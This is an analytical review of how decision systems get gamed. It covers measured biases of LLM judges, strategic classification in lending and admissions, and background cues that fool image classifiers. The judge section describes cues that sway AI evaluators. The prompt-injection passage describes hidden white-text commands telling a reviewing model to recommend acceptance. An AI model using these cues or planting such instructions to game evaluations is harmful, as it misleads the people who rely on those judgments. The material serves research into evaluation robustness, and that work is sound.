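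Each test started with a pair of answers, one known to be better, and changed one thing. Some judges give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the researchers sent the original prompts twice and subtracted these chance changes. If a judge changes 26 verdicts in 100 when a cue is present and 10 when the prompt is simply repeated, the researchers attribute 16 to the cue. The table gives this difference for six cues.

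| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Name of a famous model on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
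| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Answer order, once the most notorious source of bias in such judges, has almost no effect on the current language models in this test. It does affect the cheap typed decision models, some of which are built on the same language models. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 in 100 by two typed models built on it.

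Other work finds more variation in how much order matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released up to early 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of them about 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, each gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so a consistency check alone would have passed them. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the position of the options still affected Claude Sonnet 5's answers to moral questions but hardly affected Claude Opus 5's.

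In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, most of the cues that still affect the judges count against the text that contains them. When the better answer had an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful), the five current judges chose it between 55 and 77 percentage points less often. Padding used to help an answer when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, but now it hurts, so an entrant who still follows an old guide's advice to pad his answers is hurting his own chances.

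Some of this may be good judgement. In the tests of tone, both answers were correct and the better one was only clearer. Rewriting it in a fearful voice can easily make it less clear, and the judge would then be right to change its verdict. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so a judge that marks an answer down for them could also be right. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their figures for order and for claimed majorities don't have this weakness, because those changes leave the answers themselves unchanged.

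Citations can also have the opposite effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared a complete answer with a version that displayed citations. When asked only which it preferred, it chose the cited version in 371 of 400 comparisons and called the other 29 ties. When the instructions were to consider correctness first, it chose the cited version twice and called 398 ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version 147 times under the first instruction and never under the second. The same kind of cue can therefore attract one judge and repel another, and the operator's instructions can matter more than either tendency. In one set of these comparisons, every reason GPT-5.5 gave for choosing the cited version mentioned sources or citations, whereas the judges in the earlier study didn't mention the cue. But 96.5% of its reasons for ties also mentioned them, so again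 a mention doesn't show whether the cue decided the verdict.

The findings on length also conflict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that mostly covers older judges, found that when people called a comparison a tie but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The two results are consistent if length matters mainly when the answers are about equally good, because the effect in those cases can disappear in an average over all comparisons.

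Lukassen and colleagues saw this directly in the typed decision models, which output a probability with each verdict. In most of their tests, the cue reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also reversed confident verdicts. For most cues, then, an adversary gains a lot if their text is nearly as good as a rival's, but little if it is much worse.

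### Who gains

**Entrants to leaderboards** have the clearest opportunity, because the models being compared are often nearly level. Sclar and colleagues calculated that if one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in another layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions also changed the ranking. Developers who report their own results can choose the layout that suits their model without lying about any number, and may not think of it as cheating.

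When a language model is the judge, an entrant can try to raise its score by changing the style of its answers. Many leaderboards convert wins into a rating on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If each tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.5's preference for the cited version in the citation experiment equals a lead of about 570 points. When the model is instructed to put correctness first, the lead is less than two points. In practice, 570 points is an upper limit, because the two versions were otherwise equivalent, while real rivals differ in quality and can add citations too. But even a small fraction of that lead would reorder the top of a crowded leaderboard. The correctness instruction also has a drawback, because a judge that rates nearly every pair a tie may miss real differences, a problem termed "resolution loss" in the paper's subtitle.

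An entrant might also gain from a label about a text's origin. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges rate a text differently when a label attributes it to them or to another model. In one run, the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro that a Qwen model's selection was its own.

Sellers want a shopping assistant to rank their page above a competitor's. The closest cue that has been measured is the claimed majority, which Lukassen and colleagues tested with sentences such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". Most shops already print something similar. The cue would have changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 from current language models, but more than a quarter of those from the most susceptible typed decision models. A company that has to rank millions of pages has a strong reason to use the latter, which are cheaper. The test gave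 the claim an advantage it would lack on a seller's page, because it appeared outside the two answers, where the judge could take it for the operator's own information. A seller's claim may also be true, and popularity is some evidence of quality, so only an unsupported claim is gaming.

**Authors** whose papers or essays go through automated review could try to look more authoritative. In the earlier study of labels, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when a label attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% with the labels swapped. That is an 18-point difference from a claim that takes one sentence to make. But the study used factual answers and had the model choose between two texts. A reviewing system that scores each paper separately has no second text for comparison, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't test that kind of judging either. A careful author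 would also remove emotional language and dubious references, which current judges mark down. This would raise the score and usually improve the paper.

Job applicants are the most complicated case. The label "educated" shifted the verdicts of some older judges more than any other label did, but a qualification is often a real requirement of the job. An applicant who invents a degree is forging evidence that the employer is right to consider. An applicant who changes the layout of a CV, or copies the advertisement's wording for skills he already has, is closer to changing a spurious cue. Lukassen and colleagues also added notes to the answers, giving an assistant an identity such as "refugee". These notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral note "software engineer". They warn that this does not prove fairness, because in real applications identity shows in names, dialect or subject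 matter and seldom in an added sentence.

The four groups differ in how well they can find out what works. Developers can often run the judge themselves, but applicants will mostly depend on advice from others. Such advice can go out of date quickly, as the change in how judges treat padding shows.

### Cues and hidden instructions

A person can also put a command in the text that the judge reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an author might use white text on a white page to instruct the reviewing model to recommend acceptance. Al Masoud and colleagues treat prompt injection as an attack on the judge, but the influence of order as a reliability problem.

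A hidden instruction works because the model fails to separate the material it should assess from the instructions it should follow, but a spurious cue works even on a model that separates them perfectly. The judge that prefers the story from 2025 follows its operator's instruction to choose the better story, but bases its choice on bad evidence. A developer could therefore make a model ignore every command in a document without changing how it responds to dates, citations and tone.

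Hidden instructions are more powerful than cues, but also riskier to use. A model that obeys a hidden instruction may do almost anything it is told to, including giving top marks to a blank page, while a cue usually changes only a decision that was already close. But once somebody finds a hidden instruction, it is plain evidence of intent, and an editor can reject the paper for that reason alone. The editor has no such grounds for rejecting a paper written in a calm tone and the field's usual sentence patterns.

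Some texts are hard to classify as either cues or hidden instructions. "Experts agree that this is the best product in its class" contains no command, yet it may have been written only to influence the model. If the sentence would still sway a model that never follows instructions in the material it reads, it is a cue, and a defence against hidden instructions won't stop it.

Training a model to resist hidden instructions can also teach it to rely on spurious cues. Li and Zhao (2026) found in *The Autonomy Tax* that models trained this way can learn to react to particular keywords, and earlier work they cite found that such models can learn to react to the position of a text.

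## Applicants who change their features to suit a decision rule

Authors and job applicants usually have to guess what a language model rewards, but banks, universities and welfare offices often tell people how they decide, or applicants find out. Some applicants then change whatever the rule measures. Researchers call this *strategic classification*. An institution publishes a rule and people with limited resources make the easiest change that gets them accepted, so the rule changes the data the institution receives. This is a chosen shift, although thousands of people choose it separately and few of them mean any harm.

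*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) collects real cases. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. When local officials in Colombia learned the formula for a welfare programme, their manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

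### The cheapest change that works

Suppose an applicant has features x, and the institution's rule h gives h(x) = 1 if it accepts him and 0 if it rejects him. He picks new features

x* = argmax over x′ of [B · h(x′) − cost(x, x′)].

Here x′ is any set of features he could present, cost(x, x′) is his cost of changing from x to x′, and B is what acceptance is worth to him. "Argmax" means the x′ that maximizes the expression in brackets. This choice, x*, is his *best response*. He never spends more than B, so B is also his budget. If the institution would accept him anyway, or if acceptance would cost more than B, he changes nothing.

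A bank might score applicants on how well they manage money (c) and how they spread their spending over credit cards (s). *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar pair of actions. Taking a money-management course can make someone a better borrower, while spending differently on several cards only makes them look like one.

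The bank accepts an applicant when c + s is at least 10, but he will repay only if c is at least 6. He has c = 5, s = 3 and a budget of 4. A point of c costs him 3 and a point of s costs 1. He needs two more points, so he buys two points of s for 2, the cheapest option. The bank lends to him and he defaults. He could have bought one point of each for 4 and would then have repaid, but he had no reason to spend more under this rule.

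If the bank instead uses only c and accepts anyone whose c is at least 6, the same applicant spends 3 to raise c by one point, gets the loan and repays it.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a rule is a weighted sum and each feature has a fixed price per point, an applicant spends only on the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The bank could therefore keep s in its rule without anyone buying it, provided s has less than a third of the weight of c. With the rule c + 0.3s ≥ 6.9, for instance, the applicant again buys one point of c and repays. But s can still mislead the bank when nobody buys it. Someone with c = 5 and s = 7 passes this rule without changing anything, and defaults.

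### Telling gaming from improvement

Changing s is gaming, because it changes the decision but not the applicant's likelihood of repaying. Changing c is *improvement*, because it makes the applicant more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines the improvement that a rule causes as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. The rule is said to encourage improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. These labels are crude for a whole population. A rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, and a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if it leads ten people to improve and a thousand to game.

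An institution has to know whether the features it rewards cause the outcome it wants in order to predict which kind of change a rule will produce. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that prefers candidates who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or people who are already better engineers may contribute more. Both explanations fit the same records, but the company's preference produces better engineers only if the first is true.

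The proof makes this intuition general. It considers a hypothetical method that, given any data and the cost of changing each feature, always finds a decision rule that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists. The method could be applied to two directly linked variables, with one treated as the outcome and the costs set so that people can change only the other. If the method finds a rule, the variable people can change must be the cause; otherwise, it is the effect. Repeating this for each link would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data generally can't reveal those directions, so no method can work this well without causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes, which is true in many standard models but not all. Good incentives are still possible, because an institution can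 gain causal knowledge by running experiments.

Whether a decision rule leads applicants to improve depends on how hard each feature is to change, as well as on which features are causal. Exam grades don't cause ability, but if an employer looks only at grades and studying is easier than cheating, candidates will study, and their ability will rise along with their grades. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature still leads to improvement, because changing the cause as well is easier than changing that feature alone.

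### Two kinds of shift

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) examine how these responses affect the institution's data. The responses may shift p(x), the share of applicants who have each set of features. They may also shift p(y|x), the share of people with given features who turn out to be good borrowers.

Gaming changes both the number of applicants with each value of a feature s and the repayment rate at that value. Suppose that 100 applicants have s = 5, of whom 80 would repay, and 300 have s = 3, of whom 120 would repay. If all 300 buy two points of s, the bank sees 400 applicants with s = 5, of whom 200 will repay. The repayment rate at s = 5 falls from 80% to 50%. More data of the same kind won't help the bank separate the two groups, because the newcomers now look the same as the original 100.

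Changes to a causal feature can leave p(y|x) unchanged. Suppose 90% of applicants with c = 6 repay, and 300 people raise their c from 5 to 6. If c causes repayment, and the other causes of repayment are as common among the newcomers as among those already at c = 6, then 90% of the newcomers will repay too. There are more people at c = 6, but the score predicts repayment as well as it did before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it is much easier to handle than a change in p(y|x).

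The condition about other causes matters because if people with a low c are also less likely to have relatives who could help them with a payment, fewer than 90% of the newcomers will repay. When a rule uses causal and non-causal features together, the institution generally has to deal with both shifts at once.

### A causal rule that makes no errors

In the loan example, the bank loses nothing by ignoring s, because c alone determines who repays. The example is simpler than most real cases, in which the institution can't observe some of the causes and a spurious cue is useful because it correlates with them.

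Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study this harder case in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Suppose some applicants have family support, which the bank can't observe. These applicants repay if c is at least 5, and everyone else repays if c is at least 6. People with support also tend to have a higher s, so the bank can now learn something from s that it can't learn from c. When c is between 5 and 6, the hidden cause, family support, decides whether an applicant repays. Góis and colleagues call this range the ambiguous region.

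The theorem assumes that the observed and hidden causes together fully determine the outcome. Raising a causal feature must never make the outcome worse, whatever the hidden cause, and the underlying score must change without jumps. Everyone in the ambiguous region must be able to leave it by changing their features by a limited amount. The theorem also assumes that applicants know the rule and make the smallest change that satisfies it, measured by the distance between their old and new features.

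Under these assumptions, there is a rule that uses only causal features and makes no errors once budgets are large enough to cross the ambiguous region, even if they grow further.

In the bank example, this rule accepts anyone with c of at least 6. People who already have 6 repay whether or not they have support. People between 5 and 6 need at most one more point, which costs 3, so with a budget of 3 or more they all reach 6 and repay. Nobody below 5 would repay without raising c. Those whose budget lets them reach 6 do so and then repay, and the bank correctly rejects the rest. With a budget of only 1.5, however, a supported applicant with c = 5.2 can't reach 6, and the bank wrongly rejects him.

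The bank asks for a level of c at which everyone repays, with or without family support, so it never has to find out who has that support. The result therefore depends as much on changing applicants as on predicting what they will do.

### When the assumptions fail

If chance also affects repayment, no rule can be perfect. For this case Góis and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. They split the error after people have responded into three parts:

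total error = incomplete-information error + transfer error + entropy.

Entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if the bank knew the hidden cause. Incomplete-information error is the extra loss that arises because the bank can't see that cause. Transfer error is the loss from using a model fitted to the old data when another model would fit the new data better.

A causal rule has no transfer error if the hidden cause is unrelated to the causal features, as in the paper's causal diagram. Its incomplete-information error can't exceed the uncertainty about the hidden cause, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no factor such as family support. A rule that also uses the cue usually has a smaller incomplete-information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

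The lack of an upper limit on transfer error is less alarming than it sounds, because the penalty for overconfidence can keep growing while the share of wrong decisions stays the same. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Applicants who game the rule stop changing their features as soon as they reach 90%, and only half of them repay. Their transfer error is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If the bank demands 99% and half of them still repay, the error is 1.61, and at 99.9% it is 2.76, although half of the loans go bad in all three cases.

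The paper's simulations agree with the theory. As budgets grew, the best linear rule gave less and less weight to the spurious feature and finally ignored it. A rule that used the spurious feature did badly when the real budget was larger than the one it was tuned for. Using the spurious feature also hurt performance when it was much easier to change than the causal one. When the causal feature was easier to change, the rule that used both did slightly better.

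Góis and colleagues generated the outcomes in these tests from the causal model that the theory assumes, so the tests are better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the theory describes the real world. For one set of tests, they took applicants' incomes and ages from a real credit dataset, but they still simulated the hidden cause, the repayments and the applicants' responses. They also treated age as the spurious feature that applicants could change, although real applicants cannot change their age.

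Two of the assumptions are easy to break. One is that every change to a causal feature is real. An applicant with a forged payslip raises the income the bank sees but not his ability to repay, so people can also game a rule based on income alone. The other is that more of a causal feature never hurts. Horowitz and Rosenfeld ran a test on a spam dataset in which they had made one causal feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. A method designed to account for gaming, but not for changes in outcomes, moved 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy would have been 91% if outcomes had stayed fixed, but was actually 84%. In another of their simulations, where moving along the causal feature could turn good cases bad, the best rule used only the non-causal feature.

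### What it costs to drop a cue

Góis and colleagues also give a small example of how useful a cue can be. The causal feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Half the applicants have a hidden advantage that lowers the level of this feature they need from 0 to −0.5, and the spurious feature tends to be higher for them. The table compares a causal rule with the linear rule that works best when applicants don't change their features in response. The error rates without a response follow from the same set-up.

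| Rule | Wrong decisions if nobody responds | Wrong decisions if everybody responds with a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule for people who don't respond, using both features | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| Causal feature of at least 0 | 12.5% | 0% |

If only some applicants respond, and they are otherwise typical, the rule that uses the cue and the causal rule make equally many errors when about 23% of applicants respond. Below that share, the bank makes fewer errors by keeping the cue. The cue also remains useful when budgets are small. Even if everyone responds, the causal rule becomes the best linear rule only once the budget reaches a third.

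No applicant in this example changes the spurious feature, because the rule gives it so little weight that changing the causal feature always takes less effort. The harm comes from applicants who happen to have a high value of the spurious feature, since the rule lets them stop before they have improved enough.

Sometimes no causal feature is available. For an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app modelled on lenders that set credit limits from phone records. The app offered money to people whose phone use led it to predict, for instance, that they had a high income. Sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer, so a rule limited to causal features would have had almost none to use.

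The researchers kept the cues and paid participants to alter particular habits, to measure how easily people could change each cue. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in length. Their rule took these differences into account. Telling participants how the decision worked lowered predictive performance by 23% on average for standard models, but by only about 8% for the new rule. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people were trying to beat the rule, although for small rewards rather than a loan.

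Björkegren and colleagues also object to causal-only rules on principle. Such a rule assumes that people can't manipulate the features it includes and can manipulate the ones it leaves out without effort, when most behaviour falls somewhere in between. The objection is fair where people can fake the causal features, but weaker where they really change them, since the bank wants them to make those changes.

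Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments also favour keeping non-causal features when an institution can model how applicants respond. On credit card fraud data with simulated responses, their method, which used every feature and anticipated both shifts, was 86.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for ordinary training. Retraining on causal features alone improved much less over time. Their method's accuracy fell slowly when it treated some features as the wrong type, but sharply when it discarded them.

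### Who pays for a stricter rule

The bank in the loan example could also keep both features and raise the pass mark. An applicant with a budget of 4 can gain at most four points, so a mark of 14 cancels the gaming, because the applicants who can reach it are exactly those who started with at least 10. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, if outcomes stay fixed, a shift of this kind always restores the accuracy that a linear rule had before people responded to it.

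The stricter mark hurts good borrowers. One with c = 7 and s = 3 used to get the loan without changing anything. Now he has to buy four points of s, which uses up everything the loan is worth to him. Another, with c = 7 and s = 2, could pass the old mark by buying one point of s, which corrected the bank's mistake in rejecting him. He can't reach the new mark of 14, so the bank wrongly rejects him again.

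The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their features. If points cost twice as much in one group, a member with c = 7 and s = 3 can reach only 12. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, summarise earlier work that proved that rules that resist gaming force qualified people to spend money on looking qualified, and that unequal ability to game leads to unfair outcomes.

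When people can improve, a very strict pass mark can classify everyone correctly and still produce fewer good borrowers than a rule that encourages people to become creditworthy, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out. For a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best pass mark, once real improvement counts, lies between the ordinary mark and the strict one. With many features, Ahmadi and colleagues show that finding the rule that accepts the most good borrowers and no bad ones is NP-hard in their general linear model, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

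Applicants may even gain from a stricter rule if they are better off without a loan they can't repay. In the small example by Góis and colleagues, the stricter, causal rule accepts 75% of applicants, and none of them default. The other rule accepts 87.25%, and 16.2% of those accepted default. Acceptance is worth 0.5 to each person. If the harm from a later default is more than about 0.43 on the same scale, the average applicant is better off under the causal rule. A mortgage that ends in the loss of a home could easily do that much harm.

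Better predictions can still leave applicants worse off. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's fraud experiment, their method led more people to improve than ordinary training did, but average welfare, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 to −0.48. People had to spend more to be accepted, and the measure didn't count any later benefit from the improvement.

### Learning causes from gaming

Miller and colleagues' proof poses a problem for an institution that has only past records. Bechavod and colleagues observe that the institution's applicants may solve this problem, because each change they make to a feature is a small experiment.

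In one example, past records show that students with good school grades do well at university, and so do students whose parents drive an expensive car to the visit day. If the admissions formula rewards grades, applicants study harder and then do better at university, which confirms that grades matter. If it rewards expensive cars, families rent them for the visit day, and the car stops predicting success. The university then gives it less weight the next time it updates the formula.

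Suppose two features have always been equal, and only the first affects the outcome. A formula that gives weight α to the first and 1 − α to the second fits the past records equally well for any α. If applicants then raise the second feature by Δ, the formula's prediction is too high by (1 − α)Δ. Only α = 1 fits both the old and the new data, so retraining on both gives α = 1.

This works only for features that people change. Suppose the outcome is the first feature plus twice the second, everyone starts with zero of both, and the initial formula favours the first. Applicants change only that one, so the data contain no information about the second. A common way of choosing between equally good formulas is to take the one with the smallest weights, which gives the second feature a weight of zero. Nobody ever changes it, so the institution never discovers that it matters more. Bechavod and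 colleagues avoid this by putting a large weight on features nobody has changed yet. They prove that, under a linear model and given enough applicants, the institution then recovers all the weights accurately.

A bank might not want to pay for that knowledge, because it would have to reward features that may turn out to be worthless and make bad loans to people who acquired them. The model also assumes that the institution sees everyone's outcome, but a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to. Applicants' changes must also be real. If students cheat in their exams, grades will look useless even though learning does cause success. Retraining also did less well in Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, where it could perform badly, settle slowly or never settle.

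### Partial knowledge of the rule

So far, applicants have known the rule exactly, but many institutions keep theirs secret to prevent gaming, which changes what applicants buy. Suppose the first applicant, with c = 5 and s = 3, thinks the bank is equally likely to use c + s ≥ 10 or c ≥ 6. If the loan is worth 6 to him, his best choice is to buy one point of each feature for 4, which satisfies both rules. He then repays, so in this case uncertainty has made him improve. But he has paid more than he would have if he had known the rule, whichever it was. If the loan is worth only 4 to him, nothing he can buy has a positive expected gain, and he may give up. If the bank had announced the rule c ≥ 6, he would have become a good borrower.

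Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, find a similar trade-off in disclosing the constraints meant to make a rule treat different groups fairly. They prove that in their model, hiding these constraints lowers the number of qualified people accepted and raises everyone's costs. But publishing them can leave a wider gap between groups than having no constraints, because members of an advantaged group may use the information to game the rule.

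One compromise is to publish a list of possible constraints without saying which one is in use. Applicants start with a guess, choose the change with the best expected result, and revise their beliefs after each decision. In experiments, this led to smaller gaps between groups, and more acceptances of qualified people, than full secrecy or full disclosure. The approach depends on applicants being able to try repeatedly, so it suits someone who applies for many small loans on a phone better than someone who applies for one mortgage.

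## Whether tests on natural shifts understate the risk

Before deploying a model, an operator usually tests it on data that differ naturally from the training data, such as aerial photographs from another region or loan applications from a later year. This test measures the error rate on inputs that nobody designed to mislead the model. How far the error rate in deployment will exceed the measured rate depends on how the model's failures are spread across inputs and on the adversary's resources.

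### Average and worst-case risk

Let f be the model and Q a distribution of inputs x with right answers y. The average risk is

R(f, Q) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E is the average over Q, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, call this the expected risk. A learning algorithm tries to make it small on the training distribution, usually with a smoother measure of error.

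Let S(B) be the set of all distributions that an adversary can produce with budget B. The worst-case risk is

R_worst(f, B) = max over Q in S(B) of R(f, Q).

The worst-case risk is the maximum of R(f, Q) over all Q in S(B), so if the operator tests on a distribution Q₀ in S(B), the worst-case risk is at least R(f, Q₀). It is also at least the average risk over several such distributions, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

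A natural test can still overstate the risk if its shift is outside S(B). Suppose the truck detector misses 30% of trucks in snow but only 15% in the worst place a driver can find on a clear day. A test in snow gives 30%, which overstates the risk unless the driver can wait for snow.

### Rare failures in an average

Suppose a detector errs on 2% of photographs in which the cue holds and on 60% of those in which it is broken, and 5% of the test photographs are broken cases. The test gives

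0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%.

An adversary who always breaks the cue raises the error rate to 60%, about 12 times the test's average. The test includes cases where the cue is broken, but the other 95% of cases bring the average down.

Dilution can also make an operator choose the wrong model. A second detector might err on 4% of the photographs in which the cue holds and 30% of those in which it fails. Its test error rate would be 5.3%, slightly higher than the first detector's, although an adversary would fool it only half as often. The second detector makes fewer errors than the first once the cue fails in more than 6.25% of the inputs in deployment.

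An operator who knows the cue can avoid this by reporting the broken cases separately, if the test contains enough of them. A test of 1,000 photographs would have 50, giving a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around the 60%. If only one photograph in 1,000 breaks the cue, there is a 37% chance that the test contains no such photograph.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measured something close to dilution in CLIP. They located the parts of each picture that had led CLIP to a wrong answer and checked whether those parts lay on the object or behind it. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the background accounted for only 9.1% of the errors. They then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes against 20 new backgrounds each, such as a beach, a railway track or a living room. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The editing may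 have damaged some of the objects and caused part of the fall. Even so, the small share of background errors on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to how CLIP would perform when someone changed the backgrounds.

A test can miss the same weakness if the model may decline to answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) studied three CLIP-type models on pictures of birds with land or water behind them. Each model was set to answer the roughly 80% of pictures on which it was most confident, with confidence measured as the gap between its two highest class scores. In the group answered least often, the share answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower than overall, so an error rate for answered pictures leaves out many of the difficult ones. Changing only the background behind the same bird also altered the models' confidence, so the background itself affects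 which pictures a model declines. An adversary gains from a declined picture if the system then does nothing, but not if it alerts a person.

### Choosing among many settings

Suppose the adversary can put an object in any of 20 settings, and each setting fools the model on that object with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A test with random settings gives an error rate of 10%. The chance that none of the 20 works is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%, so the adversary has at least one setting that works for 87.8% of objects. The adversary gains this advantage by choosing among settings, even if no setting is particularly bad for the model.

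Correlated failures make the choice of setting less valuable. If the 20 settings are five places of each of four kinds, and the model makes the same decision in all places of one kind, the adversary has only four independent chances and the figure falls to 34.4%. The choice is also less valuable if the model misses some trucks more often than others. If it never misses half of the trucks, and misses each of the others with probability 0.2 per setting, the test still shows a 10% miss rate, but only 49.4% of trucks have a setting that works. In the extreme case, where the model misses a tenth of the trucks in every setting and never misses the rest, the adversary gains nothing by choosing.

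Failures can also be distributed in a way that helps the adversary more than independent failures would. If the model misses every truck in exactly two of the 20 settings, the test result is again 10%, but every driver can evade detection by choosing one of those two settings. An average of 10% is therefore compatible with a worst case anywhere between 10% and 100%.

An army that has to give all its drivers the same order benefits when the settings that hide one truck also hide the others. If failures are independent across trucks, each setting hides about a tenth of a large fleet, and no order is much better than another. If two of the 20 settings hide every truck and the other 18 hide none, one order can hide the whole fleet. A single driver, by contrast, gains nothing from choosing a setting if his truck is hidden in all of them or in none.

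Real failures are far from independent. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a few classes lost almost nothing when the background changed and a few lost more than 50 points. If each new background had fooled CLIP independently with probability 0.238, 99.6% of objects would have had at least one background that fooled it. The true share is probably lower, because CLIP can recognise some kinds of object against almost any background.

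### The ImageNet-9 background study

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) is the classic measurement of what an adversary gains by choosing a background. The researchers grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test pictures per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, which came from the same class in one version and from a random class in another.

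A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Both altered versions contain rough edges left by cutting and pasting, so the six-point difference between them is a better measure of the harm done by wrong backgrounds. Comparing the random-background score with the original score would wrongly attribute a 20-point loss to the backgrounds.

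Five networks trained on ImageNet were between 6.0 and 13.6 percentage points less accurate on images with random backgrounds than on images with same-class backgrounds. The drop was between 12.6 and 22.0 points for five networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the two groups. Training on finer classes reduced the drop only slightly, and training on up to 16 times as many pictures of the same classes hardly reduced it.

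Even these figures somewhat understate the effect of mismatched backgrounds, because about one random background in nine comes from the object's own class. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes lost 14.3 points. If matching backgrounds caused no loss, mismatched ones caused a loss of about 16 points.

The researchers then looked for the backgrounds that most often misled this ResNet-50. The most effective insect background caused it to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. When the researchers could choose any insect background for each object, the figure rose to 66.55%. When they could choose a background from any class, they could make the model predict the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5% of objects. With random backgrounds, the model had been wrong 24.4% of the time.

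The failures clearly overlapped. Choosing among all the insect backgrounds, instead of using only the best one, added less than 15 points. If failures had been independent, 36 more backgrounds would have added as much even if each worked on only 1% of objects.

The 87.5% figure may overstate the risk. The network already misclassified 10.1% of objects on same-class backgrounds, and some of those would count as successes on any background. With 450 test pictures per class, the adversary could also choose from up to 3,600 backgrounds from other classes, far more than a driver would have when parking. The 52% figure is closer to what an army could achieve with a single order, though it comes from an unusually effective background.

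Xiao and colleagues also tested a network on unmodified pictures like those it was trained on. The background turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 3% of cases, while the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. In a test on ordinary photographs, the cue therefore helps more often than it hurts.

### Newer models

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, so their figures may not apply to later models. *LeVLJEPA* (July 2026) partly repeats their test, comparing three ways of training an image encoder on about 92 million captioned pictures. A simple classifier on top of each encoder lost between 11.1 and 12.1 points when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, well within the range from 2020. The encoders were fairly small and built for comparison, so the strongest models of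 2026 could do better. The comparison also leaves out the search for the most misleading background, so quoting the 87.5% for a current model would be a mistake.

Other experiments do compare ordinary and chosen backgrounds on somewhat newer models. In *ImageNet-E* (2023), changing the background lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. The drop grew to as much as 35.5 points when the experimenters picked a busy pattern such as leopard skin, which required no computer search.

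Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, went much further by keeping the object in each of 1,000 photographs and having an image generator paint a new background. Some backgrounds followed a caption of the original scene, while others were plain colours or textures. For a final kind, they adjusted the generator step by step until the background misled a ResNet-50. The table gives average accuracy over seven models of each type.

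| Background | Standard classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
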